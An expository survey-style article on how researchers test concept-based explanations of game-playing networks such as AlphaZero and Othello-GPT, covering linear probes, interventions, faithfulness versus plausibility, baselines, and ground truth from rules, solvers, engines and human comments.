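# Testing concept-based explanations of game-playing agents against ground truth

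## What does a concept-based explanation of a game-playing agent claim?

A concept-based explanation describes a neural network's behaviour in terms that people already use for its subject. For example, it might say that a chess program declined an exchange because it would lose the bishop pair (one bishop on light squares and one on dark). Researchers have offered such explanations for programs that play chess, Go, Hex and Othello. Much of this work focuses on DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Whether anything inside it corresponds to the bishop pair is therefore an empirical question. It is hard to settle because the exchange could really lose the bishop pair even if the program declined it for another reason.

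Researchers turned to board games for this problem because these games let them check so much. *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023) cites the long history of chess knowledge, a ground truth that is far easier to validate than in science or medicine, and a numerical rating for quality of play. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) notes that in Hex, where two players fill cells to try to connect opposite edges of the board, perfect play is also available for comparison on small boards.

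### The network and the search around it

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write the network as a function

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where $s$ is the position and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The output $\mathbf{p}$, the policy, gives a probability for each move. The output $v$, the value, estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (loss) through 0 (draw) to +1 (win).

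A stack of layers connects the board to these outputs, and each layer turns one long list of numbers into another. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studies a version in which the position enters as a set of 8×8 grids, one of which marks the squares of the player's own bishops. Twenty layers follow, and each produces 16,384 numbers, called the layer's activations for that position. Two small final stages, the policy head and the value head, compute $\mathbf{p}$ and $v$ from the last layer's activations. Newer networks still end in these two heads. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a transformer, now part of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, that treats the 64 squares as separate units but keeps both heads.

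AlphaZero chooses moves by combining its network with a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a series of continuations from the current position. At each step of a continuation, the search favours moves with few visits, a high probability from the policy and a high average value from earlier simulations. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that value in the averages of the moves that led there. After a fixed number of simulations (800 a move in the training games of McGrath and colleagues' version), the agent plays the most visited move or draws one at random in proportion to the visits. Training pushes the policy towards the search's visit counts and the value towards the game's actual result, so the network learns to approximate in one pass some of what the search computed over hundreds.

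An explanation of the network therefore does not explain the agent's move on its own. Suppose the policy gives a bishop capture a probability of 0.6 and a quiet rook move 0.1. The search tries the capture, finds that it loses a knight four moves later, and spends most of its remaining simulations on the rook move, which the agent then plays. Even a fully correct account of why the policy favoured the capture would not explain why the agent played the rook move.

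How much the search adds is measurable in Elo, a rating scale on which the difference $D$ between two players predicts the stronger one's expected score, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 200 points predicts a score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-200/400}} \approx 0.76.$$

Human chess ratings run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest, according to Monroe and colleagues. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that KataGo, a leading Go program, is about 1,762 Elo stronger when it searches with 512 simulations per move than when it uses the same network without search. Taken at face value, that gap means the network alone would score about one point in 25,000 games against the full agent. In chess, a bot that used only Leela's policy reached online ratings above 2600, which *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing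 Neural Network* (2024) places clearly below the best humans. With search, Leela is a contender for strongest engine.

Even "the network" is ambiguous. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) shows a position in which AlphaZero's policy picks a winning move while its value predicts a loss. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) in effect treats AlphaZero as three different players: one follows the policy alone, one compares the values of the positions after every legal move, and one searches with 400 simulations. An explanation should specify which player it is about. McGrath and colleagues do this, restricting their study to the network because they want to study the "intuitive" side of its chess. The restriction matters because Lovering and colleagues found that in Hex the search arrived at concepts before the network encoded them. The problem disappears only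 when there is no search, as with the 270-million-parameter chess transformer that *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) analyses. That network's outputs alone decide the move, and it reaches about 2750 Elo in standard chess.

### Concepts and probes

To test a claim about a concept, researchers first have to say exactly what the concept is. The usual answer, which McGrath and colleagues adopt, is that a concept is a function $c(x)$ from positions to numbers. For the bishop pair:

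$$c(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the side to move has a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Other concepts take a range of values, such as the difference in the number of pawns or a mobility score that a programmer has defined. $c$ describes chess, not a network, and anyone with the position and the definition can compute it.

The definition needs care because one name can refer to several functions. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) uses a "bishop pair advantage" that is true only when exactly one side has the pair. When both sides still have both bishops, the function above returns 1 but this one returns "false", so a result about one may not apply to the other.

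Older chess programs defined concepts of this kind explicitly. The 2016 version of the engine Stockfish scored a position with a weighted sum of handcrafted features, which included the bishop pair, according to Silver and colleagues. Anyone could check whether the pair raised Stockfish's evaluation by looking up its weight. AlphaZero's 16,384 activations per layer are unlabeled, so researchers look for the concept in them by training a second, much smaller model.

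That model is the probe. In its simplest, linear form it computes

$$g(z) = w \cdot z + b$$

where $z$ is the list of activations at one layer, $w$ holds one weight for each activation and $b$ is a constant. The researcher runs many positions through the finished network, records $z$ for each, computes $c(x)$ for each, and then adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $g(z)$ comes as close to $c(x)$ as it can. For a yes-or-no concept, a further function squeezes $g(z)$ into a probability between 0 and 1. The network itself stays frozen throughout. McGrath and colleagues fitted their probes on up to 100,000 positions and added a penalty that drives most of the weights to zero, since a model with 16,384 free weights can easily fit accidents of its training data.

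The score comes from held-out positions, which the probe did not see while it was being fitted. For a concept with a range of values the usual score is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c(x) - g(z))^2}{\sum (c(x) - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the concept's average over the test positions. A probe that ignores the activations and always answers with the average gets 0; a perfect probe gets 1. An $r^2$ of 0.75 means that the probe's squared errors add up to a quarter of those of the constant guess.

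For a yes-or-no concept, the score is accuracy, the share of correct answers, and the test set has to contain equal numbers of positions with and without the concept. If only one position in ten had the bishop pair, a probe that always answered "no" would be 90% accurate. On a balanced set it would be 50% accurate, the same as random guessing. Pálsson and Björnsson report accuracy directly, so 0.5 means no information. McGrath and colleagues rescale it to $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the accuracy, so guessing scores 0 and an accuracy of 0.9 becomes 0.8. The two sets of numbers have to be converted to the same scale before they can be compared.

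### Encoded, used, important

The claim "AlphaZero knows about the bishop pair" could mean three things. The weakest is that the concept is encoded, meaning that someone can read it from the network's activations, typically with a probe. A stronger claim is that the agent uses the concept, so that changing this information inside the network would change the move or the evaluation. The strongest is that the concept is important, meaning that the agent would play worse without it.

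A good probe score supports only the weakest reading. The input to AlphaZero already marks the square of every bishop, and the network needs those squares to work out where the bishops can go. A linear probe could in principle find the pair there by giving each bishop a weight of 1 and setting $b$ to −1.5, which makes the result positive when the player has two bishops (they stand on opposite colours unless a pawn has promoted to a bishop). So a probe may be able to read the pair from a layer even if every later layer deals with the two bishops separately. A probe can also respond to something that merely accompanies the target property, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns. Players tend to have both bishops early in the game, when the board is full, so a probe that detected only the number of pieces would get many positions right. Testing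 on held-out positions does not rule this out, as McGrath and colleagues concede, because the two properties occur together there too. They describe their probing results as correlation, not causation.

Experiments outside board games show that a network can encode a concept at a layer without using it there. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) traced how one language model represents its conversation partner's expertise. The attribute was easiest to read at layer 8, where altering it had no effect on the output. Altering it began to matter only near layer 36. The study covered one model and 28 base conversations, so the layer numbers mean little for other networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the reverse mismatch in a vision model that counts objects. Replacing certain activations in the middle layers flipped the model's answer, although probes recovered little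 about the count from them. A failed probe therefore does not show that a network makes no use of a concept.

An agent can also use a concept that matters little to how well it plays. The bishop pair might tip the policy between two equally good moves, which changes the agent's choice without making its play better or worse. It might mislead the policy in positions where the search then corrects the error. And if the network also tracks how freely each bishop can move, it could lose the concept of the bishop pair and play almost as well. Only games can show how much a concept matters. When Pálsson and Björnsson withheld positions with the bishop pair from the training of Stockfish's evaluation network, the engine's rating fell by 21.7 Elo. Withholding positions with the knight pair lowered it by 10.0, though probes detected the two concepts almost equally well. A loss of 21.7 Elo corresponds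 to a score of 46.9% against the normally trained engine, so even an "important" concept can have a small effect on results.

### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation can fail all of these tests and still convince a strong player. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that language processing research often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. A grandmaster who agrees that a move "keeps the bishop pair" confirms only that this is a sensible description of the move.

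They also reject tests that compare an explanation with a human expert's answer, because an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes too. For example, if a chess network gives up a winning attack because it overvalues its bishops, a faithful explanation will reflect that error, and an expert who grades explanations on whether the chess reasoning is sound will give it a low grade.

Usefulness is no better as a test of whether an explanation describes how a model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) used chess puzzles to teach people forks and pins, with no explanations, placebic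 ones (which have the form of an explanation but no useful content), or informative ones. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the learners' scores could show what helps people learn, but not why the engine recommended its moves.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must differ from it somewhere. They would rather ask how faithful it is, for which model and on which inputs. An explanation of a chess network might be faithful in endgames but not in openings. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available measures rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

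### Explaining the agent or the position

In board games, the most tempting unfaithful explanations are true of the position but don't describe why the agent chose its move. Most game commentary explains the position, and so does some software. DecodeChess, as McGrath and colleagues describe it, counts a concept as relevant only if a large engine search proves that it affects the course of the game. BinProp, the method in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026), looks for concepts that appear more often in winning positions than in losing ones. That can be a good way to find out why a move is strong, but the criterion does not involve any network's activations, and by itself it gives no reason to think that a particular agent played the move because of those concepts.

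Facts about a position are the same for every agent that faces it, so they alone cannot explain why two agents favour different moves. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights and compared the networks' policies after the opening moves of the Ruy Lopez (1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5). Two of the networks gave the pawn move 3...a6 probabilities of 89.2% and 85.8%. The other two gave the knight move 3...Nf6, the Berlin defence, probabilities of 92.8% and 88.9%. Opening theorists see no great difference between the two replies.

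## What ground truth does a board game provide?

To test whether a network encodes a concept, a researcher needs labels that give the concept's correct value in each test position. The rules of a board game determine some labels, and a solver can determine others in small games. For the rest, researchers use chess engines, concepts that programmers have written as code, or the comments of human players. Some of these sources are far more reliable than others, but all of them describe only the position. The AlphaZero networks that disagreed about the Ruy Lopez received the same board, so even perfect labels for that board would not show what each network computed.

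### Facts fixed by the rules

The most reliable labels are facts such as which piece stands on a square, whether a move is legal and whether a king is in check. A short program can compute them, and people who know the rules will agree on them.

Bookkeeping can still introduce mistakes. In Othello, where players take turns placing discs, a player without a legal move has to pass, and some game records leave the pass out. Assigning the odd-numbered moves to Black then gives the wrong player to move until the next pass. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) avoid this by replaying every game through a program that implements the rules.

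Such programs can contain errors too. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had language models write the weights of game-playing networks, along with programs to check the results. One model wrote a chess endgame network and a checker that both wrongly treated a king's capture of an undefended rook as illegal. A legality check of the network's moves in every position missed the error, which was discovered only when the model played out full games.

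### Exact values in solved games

In small games a computer can also settle who is winning. Let $v(s)$ be 1 if the player to move in position $s$ can force a win, −1 if the opponent can, and 0 if best play leads to a draw. After a move $a$ it is the opponent's turn, so the sign flips:

$$v(s) = \max_a \left[-v(s_a)\right]$$

where $s_a$ is the position after the move. The rules give the values of finished games, and the equation carries those values back one move at a time.

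Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, grade networks against exact solvers. Connect Four has about $10^{12}$ positions, and for any of them their solver returns the result and the number of moves until the game ends in less than a second. Their solver for Hex on a 7×7 board, which has about $10^{22}$ positions, exploits special properties of the game and returns only the winner. To explain a network's choice between two winning moves, we can use the Connect Four solver to check whether one wins faster, but the Hex solver gives no grounds for calling either better. For Othello on the full 8×8 board and Go on a 9×9 board, Boige and colleagues know of no practical exact solver, so they compare programs by playing matches.

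In chess, exact values are known only near the end of the game. A tablebase stores the value of every position with a given set of pieces, which a program computes backwards from checkmate. Garrido Merchán built two small ones. With king and rook against king, there are 175,168 legal positions with the stronger side to move, and the longest forced win takes 16 moves. With a queen instead of the rook, the figures are 144,508 positions and 10 moves. Both maximum lengths match published values. Public tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, so they leave out openings and almost all middlegames, where players talk most about king safety.

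An exact value gives the result of best play but not the reason for it, so it cannot replace a concept. It can also mislead when used to grade the network's own evaluation. Boige and colleagues point out that a value function with a constant error looks inaccurate but still picks the best moves. For example, if a network rates every position 0.2 too high, the order of the moves stays the same.

### Engine evaluations and concepts written as code

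For the rest of chess, researchers rely on engines. A modern engine's score after a deep search is usually better than any human's judgement, but it is still an estimate that can change with a longer search or a new version of the program.

McGrath and colleagues took some of their concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, which scores a position without looking ahead. They used the total score and its components, such as material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space. For many components, Stockfish computes one number for White and one for Black, and the concept is the difference. They also programmed 116 concepts of their own, including forks, pins and various pawn structures.

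A concept defined in code is exact in the sense that everyone who runs Stockfish 8 on a position gets the same king-safety score. Whether that score matches what a strong player means by king safety is a matter of judgement. McGrath and colleagues call their choice of ground truth arbitrary, because other engines, other versions of Stockfish and individual grandmasters would assess positions differently.

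Probe results are especially hard to interpret for concepts that combine facts with weights. Stockfish's threat score depends on which threats exist and how much weight Stockfish gives each one. If a probe predicts that score badly, the network may not compute the threats, or it may compute them all and weigh them differently. McGrath and colleagues lean towards the second kind of explanation, since their probes predicted specific threats well, such as a possible queen capture.

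### When the label is the problem

McGrath and colleagues found an example of a misleading label in Stockfish's total score. They fitted a linear probe to predict this score from the tenth layer of the fully trained AlphaZero network, then examined the 0.05% of test positions with the largest squared errors, about 15 of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen, often without giving anything up in exchange.

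Suppose Black has just taken White's queen, and White is about to take Black's queen in return. White is a queen behind on a count of the pieces, and an evaluation function that does not look ahead will score the position accordingly. Stockfish avoids this error because its search follows a series of captures further before it applies the function. AlphaZero's search has no such extension and can stop in the middle of the exchange, where it relies on the network's value. For that value to be useful, the network has to take the coming recapture into account.

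The probe may therefore have mispredicted Stockfish's number because AlphaZero's activations contained something that Stockfish's function leaves out. The positions with the worst errors shared a feature that matters in chess, and their activations lay close together on a two-dimensional map of the layer. If the probe had just been too weak, its worst errors would probably have had little in common. This was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage the researchers tried, and they did not tune the cutoff, so they had not searched for a good example.

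Twelve positions are not many, and the case would be stronger with a count of how often Black's queen could be captured in positions the probe got right. McGrath and colleagues think the example is probably exceptional and that many probe errors are ordinary failures. But anyone who treated the Stockfish score as the truth would have attributed these 12 errors to gaps in AlphaZero's chess knowledge, when the score did not reflect the queen capture.

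### Comments by human players

Some concepts are too vague to program. Go players, for instance, use *sente* for a general state of influence or tempo, and nobody has a precise rule for when it applies. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) instead used written comments from 10,000 games on the Go Teaching Ladder, a site where volunteers reviewed lower-ranked players' games move by move. The 9,524 games on full-size boards had 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

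The first set of labels came from simple rules applied to the board, such as counting four adjacent stones of one colour in a row as a wall. The second set recorded whether the comment on a position contained each of 30 common Go terms. Linear probes were then fitted to every layer of two networks, one trained to imitate recorded games and the other, ELF OpenGo, trained by reinforcement learning in the manner of AlphaGo Zero.

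Each probe's score was its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random position with the label above a random position without the label. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. Probes for labels from the board averaged 0.96 on the imitation network and 0.98 on ELF OpenGo, while probes for labels from comments averaged 0.68 and 0.70.

Tomlin and colleagues blame most of this gap on the labels. Reviewers mention things that never happened in the game and leave out things that both players can see. *Atari*, a threat to capture stones on the next move, is one of the simplest facts about a Go board, yet the probes predicted the word with an AUC of only 0.69 and 0.73. Even a network that represented every atari perfectly would lack information about which ones a reviewer would mention. The probes did worse on words with an everyday meaning, such as "up" (0.56 and 0.58).

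The comments did carry some signal, since the Go terms were easier to predict than a set of 60 control words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained one. But the control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than *ko* (a repetitive capture sequence), which scored 0.80 and 0.86. Tomlin and colleagues suspect that such control words appear alongside particular Go concepts. If so, a high score for a Go term could also come from something else that reviewers tend to discuss in the same positions.

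The probes also found the two sets of labels most easily at different depths, with walls and other board patterns in early layers and the words from comments in later ones. Tomlin and colleagues take this as a sign that the later layers encode more abstract ideas. But the reason may be more mundane, since later layers are closer to the choice of a move and reviewers comment on moves.

### Truth about the mechanism

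Even perfect labels cannot show how an agent chose its move, because different computations can produce the same moves. Constructing the game does not solve this problem. Boige and colleagues generate artificial games in a way that determines their exact values, but a network trained on such a game still develops a computation that nobody specified. Researchers can know the mechanism in advance only if someone builds it into the network.

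Garrido Merchán's networks meet this condition. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote every weight of the networks in his main series from the rules of each game, without training them. The simplest network plays Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from one of several piles and whoever takes the last object wins. The winning strategy is to write the pile sizes in binary and leave an even number of 1s in each column. With piles of 1, 4 and 6 (001, 100 and 110), the right move is to reduce the 6 to a 5 (101).

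This strategy rests on an operation called exclusive or, which returns 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The network computes it with two units, each of which replaces negative numbers with 0:

$$\text{XOR}(a,b) = \max(0,\,a+b) - 2\max(0,\,a+b-1)$$

If both bits are 0, the result is 0. If one of them is 1, the result is 1 − 0 = 1, and if both are 1, it is 2 − 2 = 0. The network combines such units to compute the size that each pile would need to have, and it gives the highest score to a move that produces that size. With three piles of up to seven objects, it never loses from a winning position. The explanation that this network computes the exclusive or of the pile sizes is correct about the mechanism, and anyone can confirm it in the weights.

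The network for Wythoff's game plays just as well but works differently. The game has two piles, and a player may also remove the same number of objects from both. The player to move loses if the piles contain $\lfloor n\varphi \rfloor$ and $\lfloor n\varphi^2 \rfloor$ objects for some whole number $n$, where $\varphi \approx 1.618$ is the golden ratio and the brackets mean rounding down. For piles of up to seven, this gives (0, 0), (1, 2), (3, 5) and (4, 7). No network of fixed size can compute this formula for every $n$ with the operations that Claude had to use, so Claude stored the answers for individual positions in a table with 57 entries.

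The network looks up its moves in a list, so it would be false to say that it chooses them by applying the golden-ratio rule. An observer might well give that explanation, though, because the rule is true of every position in the game and would fit every move the network makes.

The same thing can happen with two networks for one game. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 each wrote a network for a small version of Dots and Boxes. Both networks achieve the best possible result from all 4,095 unfinished positions, so the game's exact values can't be used to distinguish them, even though Sonnet's combines a handful of tactical rules with 556 stored exceptions and Opus's needs only 367 exceptions.

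Garrido Merchán built these networks to find out how far a language model can take this kind of construction. Because their mechanisms are known, others could use them to test an interpretability method, for example by checking whether it wrongly reports a golden-ratio rule in the Wythoff network. Their main weakness is poor play in larger games. The network for standard Connect Four won more than 99% of its games against random moves but lost all 800 against a program that searched four moves ahead. A method that correctly explained these networks might still fail on one that learned to play well by training.

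Researchers had built known mechanisms into transformers before, though mostly for small algorithmic tasks. Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023), from DeepMind, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so users know which layer computes which variable. However, compiled weights look very different from trained ones. InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) narrows that difference by training networks in the usual way while forcing them to follow a chosen circuit.

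### Othello-GPT and its hidden board

Ordinary trained networks come without a blueprint, so researchers have to infer how they work. The network they have studied most intensively in this way is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is an eight-layer transformer with about 25 million weights that predicts the next move from a list of previous moves. Researchers usually train it on 20 million games in which both sides chose legal moves at random. Because this training teaches the network to predict legal moves and doesn't reward winning, results about it concern its grasp of the rules and provide little evidence about strategy.

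Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves, whereas AlphaZero's input marks every piece on the board. In Othello, a new disc has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change owner many times in a game, so Othello-GPT would have to work out each disc's current owner from the moves. The rules determine the correct contents of all 64 squares after every move, so researchers can check whether the network does this. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the alternative as exploiting superficial statistics of the move lists.

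Li and colleagues recovered the board from Othello-GPT's activations with non-linear probes, which are themselves small neural networks. The probe, rather than Othello-GPT, may therefore have computed the board, an objection that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats.

Li and colleagues largely answered this question with an intervention. They picked a square, changed the activations to encode a different state of that square, and let the network continue its computation. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one. The probe plays no part in this prediction, so the edit must have changed information that the network uses. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), the researchers changed the activations for the latest move in several layers, although editing a single layer also had some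 effect. Editing several layers makes sense if the network builds its representation of the board gradually and uses it along the way.

Later in 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes were enough if the labels changed. Instead of asking whether a disc was black or white, they asked whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Suppose the network stores $m = 1$ for "mine" and $m = -1$ for "theirs", and also $t = 1$ if Black is to move and $t = -1$ if White is. A disc is then black when $m$ and $t$ are equal and white when they differ. A linear probe for "black" computes

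$$g = w_1 m + w_2 t + b$$

and should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. In the two black cases, $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, the values of $g$ add up to $2b$, so $b$ has to be positive. In the two white cases, $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, they also add up to $2b$, so $b$ has to be negative. No linear probe can meet both conditions. A non-linear probe can, because this is the exclusive or again, which took only two units in the Nim network.

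The rules supply both "black" and "mine" as correct labels, but only "mine" matches the way the network arranges its activations. A linear probe can therefore fail even when every label is correct, because the researcher described the board in the wrong terms. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that linear probes trained with the right terms exceed 99% accuracy from the end of layer four onwards. Editing activations along the directions these probes identify also changes the predicted moves in the same way as before.

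Some of that accuracy is easy to achieve. Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe score means little until one knows how well simple features of the input predict the same thing. In Othello, a square is occupied if it is one of the four starting squares or if its name appears in the move list, so a probe can tell empty squares from full ones without any information about flips. Predicting who owns each disc is harder because flips change ownership.

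Cao and colleagues tested this part directly. They collected 1,000 positions in which the move played flipped exactly one disc, and paired that move with another legal move from the same position that did not flip that disc. The two move lists differed only in their last entry. After the two moves, the probe's readings for the disc were about 14 logits (units of log-odds) apart, a very large gap. The decoded board therefore reflects the consequences of a move as well as the square where it lands.

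### One procedure or many local rules?

Finding a correct board inside the network does not show that the network updates it as a person would, by applying one rule to every line. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) gives a rival account, in which the network has many local rules, each for its own pattern of discs. Cao and colleagues report that a neuron in an early layer becomes active after a move that traps discs, and that the neuron updates the network's representation of the board so that those discs change owner.

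*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extended the search to neurons throughout the network. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a decision tree that predicts its activity from the true state of the board. Each tree gives a list of conditions, any of which makes the neuron active. A condition might be that c4 is mine, d4 is theirs and e4 is empty, which would make e4 a legal move because it traps the disc on d4. Neurons that detect such trapping patterns were concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

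The local rules are consistent with the results from the probes and the interventions. Many local rules can together keep a board up to date, and the edits show that the predicted moves depend on that board. But the local rules call into question the stronger claim that the network has learned the rules of Othello in their general form. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that deep networks often have a "fractured" understanding, in which competence is spread over fragments that each work locally. The labels for the squares cannot settle whether the network has learned general rules or many local ones, since both accounts predict the same board unless a local rule is missing.

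Tests on whole sequences of moves are better at finding such gaps. If two openings lead to the same board with the same player to move, the same moves are legal after both, so a network that tracks the board should make the same predictions after both. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games predicted a next move after one opening but not after another that led to the same position. When they replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. The version trained on random games did not show these failures, perhaps because random play covers far more of the possible boards. Cao and colleagues take this as a warning that a network can score almost perfectly on legal moves and on board decoding while relying on memorised patterns.

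The version trained on random games also makes mistakes. Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 games, and 115 contained at least one illegal move. If the errors are spread evenly over the 58 moves that the network generates in a game, the error rate is only about 0.2% per move, which a test of single moves could easily miss.

They then tested whether illegal moves can be detected from the activations. They replaced one move in a real game with an illegal one and kept all the earlier moves the same. The illegal move either landed on an occupied square, trapped no discs, or was legal only for the other player. Linear probes distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy on held-out games, compared with 50% for guessing. When the probes also classified the kind of violation, accuracy was 78%, compared with 25% for guessing. Moves to occupied squares were the hardest to identify,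 which is odd because they are easy to spot in the move list, where the same square appears twice.

A second detector needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how much the activations change from one move to the next and flags changes that are unusually small for that stage of the game. It ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, so the scores for the two groups overlap heavily.

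Cao and colleagues present these results as correlations and leave causal tests to later work. Both detectors also use activations from after the illegal move has entered the list, so they can detect the network's response to a violation but do not explain why the network itself produces an illegal move in about one game in nine.

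## Is the concept in the network, or could it be read off the board?

Unlike Othello-GPT, AlphaZero receives the whole board as input, so a probe that detects the bishop pair on layer 10 with 99% accuracy may reveal nothing about what AlphaZero learned. The same problem affects almost every concept in this research, because researchers define them as functions of the position. In one of the few exceptions, McGrath and colleagues probed for whether the player in a recorded game went on to capture on a particular square, which the board alone doesn't determine.

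### Can a layer add information?

Strictly speaking, it can't. The mutual information $I(C;Z)$ between a concept $C$ and a set of activations $Z$ is the amount by which knowing $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about $C$. If half of the test positions have the bishop pair, that uncertainty is one bit, and the board removes all of it. Each layer of AlphaZero computes its activations from the previous layer alone, so the data-processing inequality applies:

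$$I(C;Z^0) \ge I(C;Z^1) \ge \dots \ge I(C;Z^{20})$$

Here $Z^0$ is the input and $Z^{20}$ is the last layer before the policy and value heads. A computation can preserve or lose information about a concept, but it can't create any. If this were all that mattered, the input would be the best place to look for any concept, and there would be no reason to probe the later layers.

McGrath and colleagues reply that information can be present but hard to extract. Encrypting an image preserves everything in it, but a person looking at the result can't tell what it shows. Similarly, the position determines whether White can capture Black's queen, but a linear probe on the input has to give a white rook on d1 the same weight whether or not a pawn blocks its path. If a later layer has a unit that is active only when the capture is possible, a probe on that layer needs just one weight.

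The journal version of the study, from 2022, makes this precise with a measure called predictive V-information, which counts only the information that a limited reader can extract. Suppose the reader can use only linear functions. Without the activations, the best it can do is guess the concept's average, and its mean squared error is the concept's variance. With the activations, the error falls to that of the best linear probe $g$. The reduction is

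$$\mathrm{Var}(c) - \mathbb{E}\left[(c - g(z))^2\right] = r^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(c)$$

so this kind of information is proportional to $r^2$. It can rise from one layer to the next while the mutual information stays the same or falls. McGrath and colleagues therefore interpret a rising score as a sign that the network is making the concept more accessible to a linear reader. That is a claim about a difference between two scores, and it depends on where the second score comes from.

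### What to compare a probe with

The weakest baseline for a probe is a constant guess. Beating it shows only that the probe's accuracy doesn't come from imbalanced labels alone. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), the original Othello-GPT paper, reports that a probe that calls every square empty is wrong only 47% of the time. Balanced test sets remove this imbalance for yes-or-no concepts in chess, but a probe could still read the concept off the board, since the board is the network's input.

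A probe on the raw input tests whether the concept could be read off the board. If it does as well as the probe on layer 10, ten layers of computation have not made the concept easier to read. This comparison rules out the simplest concepts, such as the number of pawns, which a linear probe can count by giving every pawn the same weight.

An untrained network is usually a harder baseline to beat than the raw board, because its random layers also compute non-linear combinations of the input. AlphaZero's input has 8×8×119 = 7,616 numbers, and each layer turns them into 16,384 such combinations. In the earlier example, no linear probe could compute the exclusive or of two bits, but two non-linear units were enough. Among thousands of random units, some will respond to useful combinations of pieces by chance, and the probe can use them. Comparing the trained network with one of the same design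 and random weights removes the part of the probe's score that comes from the design.

In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) trained AlphaZero-style agents on small boards and probed them throughout training. In the 6×6 network, probes could detect a material advantage and a mate threat before training began, so anyone who probed only the trained network could have mistakenly credited self-play for both concepts. In the 4×5 network, the material advantage became detectable only during training. The researchers attribute the difference to the 6×6 network's larger size and its skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. The experiment can't separate these causes because the networks differ in both respects and play on different boards.

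Often the trained network wins easily. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) probes transformers that receive a chess game as a list of moves. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (how many of the probe's positive answers are right) with recall (how many of the real cases it finds). For the player's own bishops, an eight-layer network scored 0.994 after training and 0.489 with random weights. For empty squares, the figures were 0.993 and 0.821. The 0.821 need not come from the network at all. If 70% of the squares are empty, a probe that always answers "empty" has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, which gives

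$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 1}{0.7 + 1} \approx 0.82.$$

A result is harder to interpret when a probe does little better on the trained network than on an untrained one. In *Emergent World Representations*, linear probes did only marginally better on the trained Othello-GPT than on a randomised copy, and the researchers took this to mean that any representation of the board inside the network had no simple linear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that this held only for the labels "black" and "white", because linear probes succeeded with the labels "mine" and "theirs".

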